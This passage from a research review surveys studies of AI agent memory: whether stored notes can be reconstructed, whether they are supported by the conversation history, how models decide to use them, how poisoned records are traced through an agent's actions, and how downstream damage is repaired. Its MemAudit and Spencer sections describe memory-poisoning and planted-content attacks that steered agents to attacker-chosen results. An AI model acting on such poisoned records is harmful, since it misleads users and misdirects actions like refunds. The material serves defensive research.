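A fifth system, Mem-T, scored 0.47 from five items, but its whole store was often too large for the reconstructing model to take in.

Ma and colleagues conclude that successful assistance and recoverable memory are distinct capabilities. Their results show that an agent can help a user without leaving a usable memory behind. But an agent with no memory completed almost every task, so these tasks could not show whether better memory produces better help. In another test, which required answers that fit the user's character, all three memory systems in the table beat the agent without memory. They ranked in the same order as on their five-item scores, although the differences between them were small.

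The full-transcript system stored every turn word for word, so it cannot have lost anything the user disclosed. Yet about a third of the facts judged to have been disclosed scored below 0.75. Those losses must come from the reconstruction, the scoring or the judgment that the user had disclosed the fact. A score of 0.62 is therefore probably close to the ceiling for this test, and A-Mem and Mem0 nearly reached it with less than half as much text. They lost more when the reconstructing model had to rely on their search.

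One-off events were the hardest to recover. These three systems scored 0.42 to 0.45 on them from the whole store, and 0.76 to 0.77 on preferences about how the user liked to be helped. The reconstructed event had to include its consequence for the user, which a note about the event can easily omit.

The whole-store test examines the agent's stored records without running the agent, but it needs an answer key, which exists only because the researchers invented the users.

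### True parts, unsupported whole

For real users, the original conversation is the closest available ground truth. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) check whether a note follows from the history available when the model wrote it. Their method, DerivAudit, breaks each note into the facts, relations and qualifications that the history would have to support. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence of the move, the job and the causal link.

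One note in their data was about a woman named Sharon Brown. In the history, she hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive social network. In the note, she was actively building the academy and her network supported that effort. The history included neither her work on the academy nor her network's support for it.

Liu and Zhao audited 400 notes based on two public collections of long conversations. The passages the writing model cited did not sufficiently support 42.5% of notes in one collection and 51.0% in the other. Searching the rest of the earlier history found the missing support for about 60% of these, so an auditor who relied on citations alone would reject many valid notes. Roughly a fifth of all notes remained unsupported. The search added at most 12 passages, so it may have missed some evidence.

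This kind of audit needs the history and a way to verify notes, but not the agent's policy. However, the verification is unreliable. Liu and Zhao used three language models to decide which notes to admit to memory. Depending on the model and method, this admitted between 59% and nearly 90% of the 78 notes labelled unsupported. When the researchers asked for four additional checks on details known to be true, the share of valid notes accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6% for Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% for Llama, but barely changed for Qwen.

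Notes can also change after a model first writes them. By the fourth round of rewriting, the share of notes with altered timing had risen from 8.4% to 69.7% for Gemma and from 7.0% to 91.1% for Qwen. The writer settings and the set of notes also varied between rounds, so repeated rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

Errors in notes tend to show up in later answers. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, generated the facts of fictional users' lives before generating their chats and emails, so the correct answers were known. Agents failed 24% of questions that depended on poorly written facts, compared with 2% for well-written ones. This is a correlation, since the memory systems also differed in other ways.

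Spencer also found that preserving who said what helped when test messages contained planted false content. A store that recorded other people's claims as claims led to no false assertions on 14 questions, each asked three times. The full transcript also resisted the false content, but some stores that turned claims into plain statements did not. Zero failures on 14 questions is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19%, and the planted content was not adapted to get around the defences.

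### Deciding what to do with a memory

An accurate note can still be the wrong one to act on. In *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose whether to use a retrieved memory, ignore it, update it or ask the user for clarification. On their first 480 examples, prompting the model to label the memory's state, such as "active" or "superseded", before choosing seemed to help. Accuracy rose by 14.8 percentage points for Llama-3.3-70B and 10.2 for Qwen3-32B.

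An audit of the examples undermined this result. A simple classifier based on word frequencies picked the correct decision 89.6% of the time, so the wording largely revealed the answer. "Ignore" was never the correct answer. The new prompt also changed other things, including the definitions, the length and whether the model had to give reasons, so it is unclear whether the label caused the gain.

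Chen and colleagues then built 160 new examples in 40 groups of four. The task stays the same within each group and only the history changes. In one group, the agent has to choose a flight seat for a user called Jordan.

| What the history contains | Correct decision |
|---|---|
| An earlier and a later note both give an aisle seat for flights | Use |
| All the notes are about train seats | Ignore |
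| A later note replaces a window seat with a bulkhead aisle seat | Update |
| Jordan's flight seat depends on the situation, which the task does not specify | Ask |

On these examples, asking for the label raised accuracy by 0.6 points for Llama and 3.3 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and neither gain was statistically significant. Showing the models definitions of the four states without asking for a label raised it by 9.2 and 5.0 points, respectively. But the definitions closely paraphrased the four decisions, so they may simply have made the question clearer.

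Without the label or definitions, Llama was right 44.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its published precision and recall imply that it chose "update" in about 71% of cases and correctly chose "ignore" once in 120 opportunities. It never got all four examples in a group right.

Two people who read the same histories agreed with the answer key on all 160 examples. An inspector can therefore use these records to work out what an agent should do, but not to predict what a particular model will do. Even the model's stated decision may be a poor guide to its actions, as models' answers were in the file-lock experiments. This study never let the models act, so it could not check this.

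### Finding the record behind a harmful action

Establishing that a record influenced an action requires another run of the agent. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, a separate project from Ma and colleagues' benchmark despite the name, start from a harmful output that someone has already noticed. They remove each retrieved record in turn, run the agent again and calculate

influence of a record = harm of the original output − harm after removing the record.

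In the refund example, let harm be 1 if the money goes to the card and 0 if the customer gets store credit. If removing the note leads to store credit, the note's influence is 1. But if a second note contains the same information, removing only one of them still sends the money to the card. Each note then has an influence of 0, although together they caused the refund to the card.

Tan and colleagues therefore add a score for how strongly a record contradicts others on similar subjects. Calculating it requires the store, a model that measures text similarity and a model that detects contradictions, but not the agent. They combine this score with the influence score, giving influence a weight of 0.6, and delete the highest-ranked records.

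They tested the method on stores in which 15 to 20% of the records were malicious. These records steered the agent to the attacker's chosen result in 50 to 83% of trials, depending on the model and task. After the deletions, the attack success rate fell to zero in five of the six model-task combinations and to 10% in the sixth. Attacks still succeeded in 28 to 48% of trials when the method used only the influence score, and in 32 to 50% when it used only the contradiction score.

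The near-perfect result depends heavily on the weight. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8, attack success stayed between 19% and 40%. Tan and colleagues report that 0.6 worked best on these same tests, but an investigator facing an unfamiliar attack would not know which weight to choose.

The method also breaks down when too many records are poisoned. In a question-answering task with GPT-4o, the attack success rate after cleaning was 0% when 20% of records were poisoned, 60% when 25% were, and 90% when 50% were. At the higher levels, the poisoned records support one another, so removing one has little effect and none looks unusual. If the agent did not log what it retrieved, the auditor also has to repeat the search, which may return different records.

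### Repairing what came after

Deleting the bad note does not undo its consequences. The agent may have used it in a plan, issued the refund, and written another note, "Card refund completed, use the card next time". *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair that follows the links from the bad note to these later steps.

Their software uses the agent's log to connect each record to the claims, plans, actions and new records that cite it or derive from it. It follows these connections forward from the faulty record, and doesn't treat a step as contaminated just because it came later. The software deletes the faulty record and disables unsupported notes derived from it, but keeps steps that have independent support. For example, it would keep the refund plan if an account page also listed the card as the customer's preference. It then reruns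 only the affected steps that could matter for the final answer.

On 150 test cases, the new method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a repair in which a language model judged what to change. It also used 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the agent used the repaired store again, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the language-model repair. On 50 cases adapted from longer task histories, the new method recovered 68.0%, and the next-best method recovered 54.0%.

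Two lenient rules may contribute to the recurrence. The software keeps a plan that sets both a destination and a budget if one clean source supports only the destination, though DerivAudit would reject such partial support. The software also disables a derived note only if it repeats a specific detail from the faulty record, such as a number or date, so a note that passes on the same error in general terms stays active.

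The repair also assumes that someone has already identified the faulty record and that the log is complete. If a link is missing, the repair can miss steps that the faulty record affected. Because the links show only what a step cited or built on, the software may also rerun a step that would have come out the same without the faulty record.

Changing the agent's memory cannot recover the refunded money, because the refund took place outside that memory. *Always-On Agents* cites work showing that an agent restored to an earlier point and rerun may word its request slightly differently, so that the payment service treats it as new and pays again.
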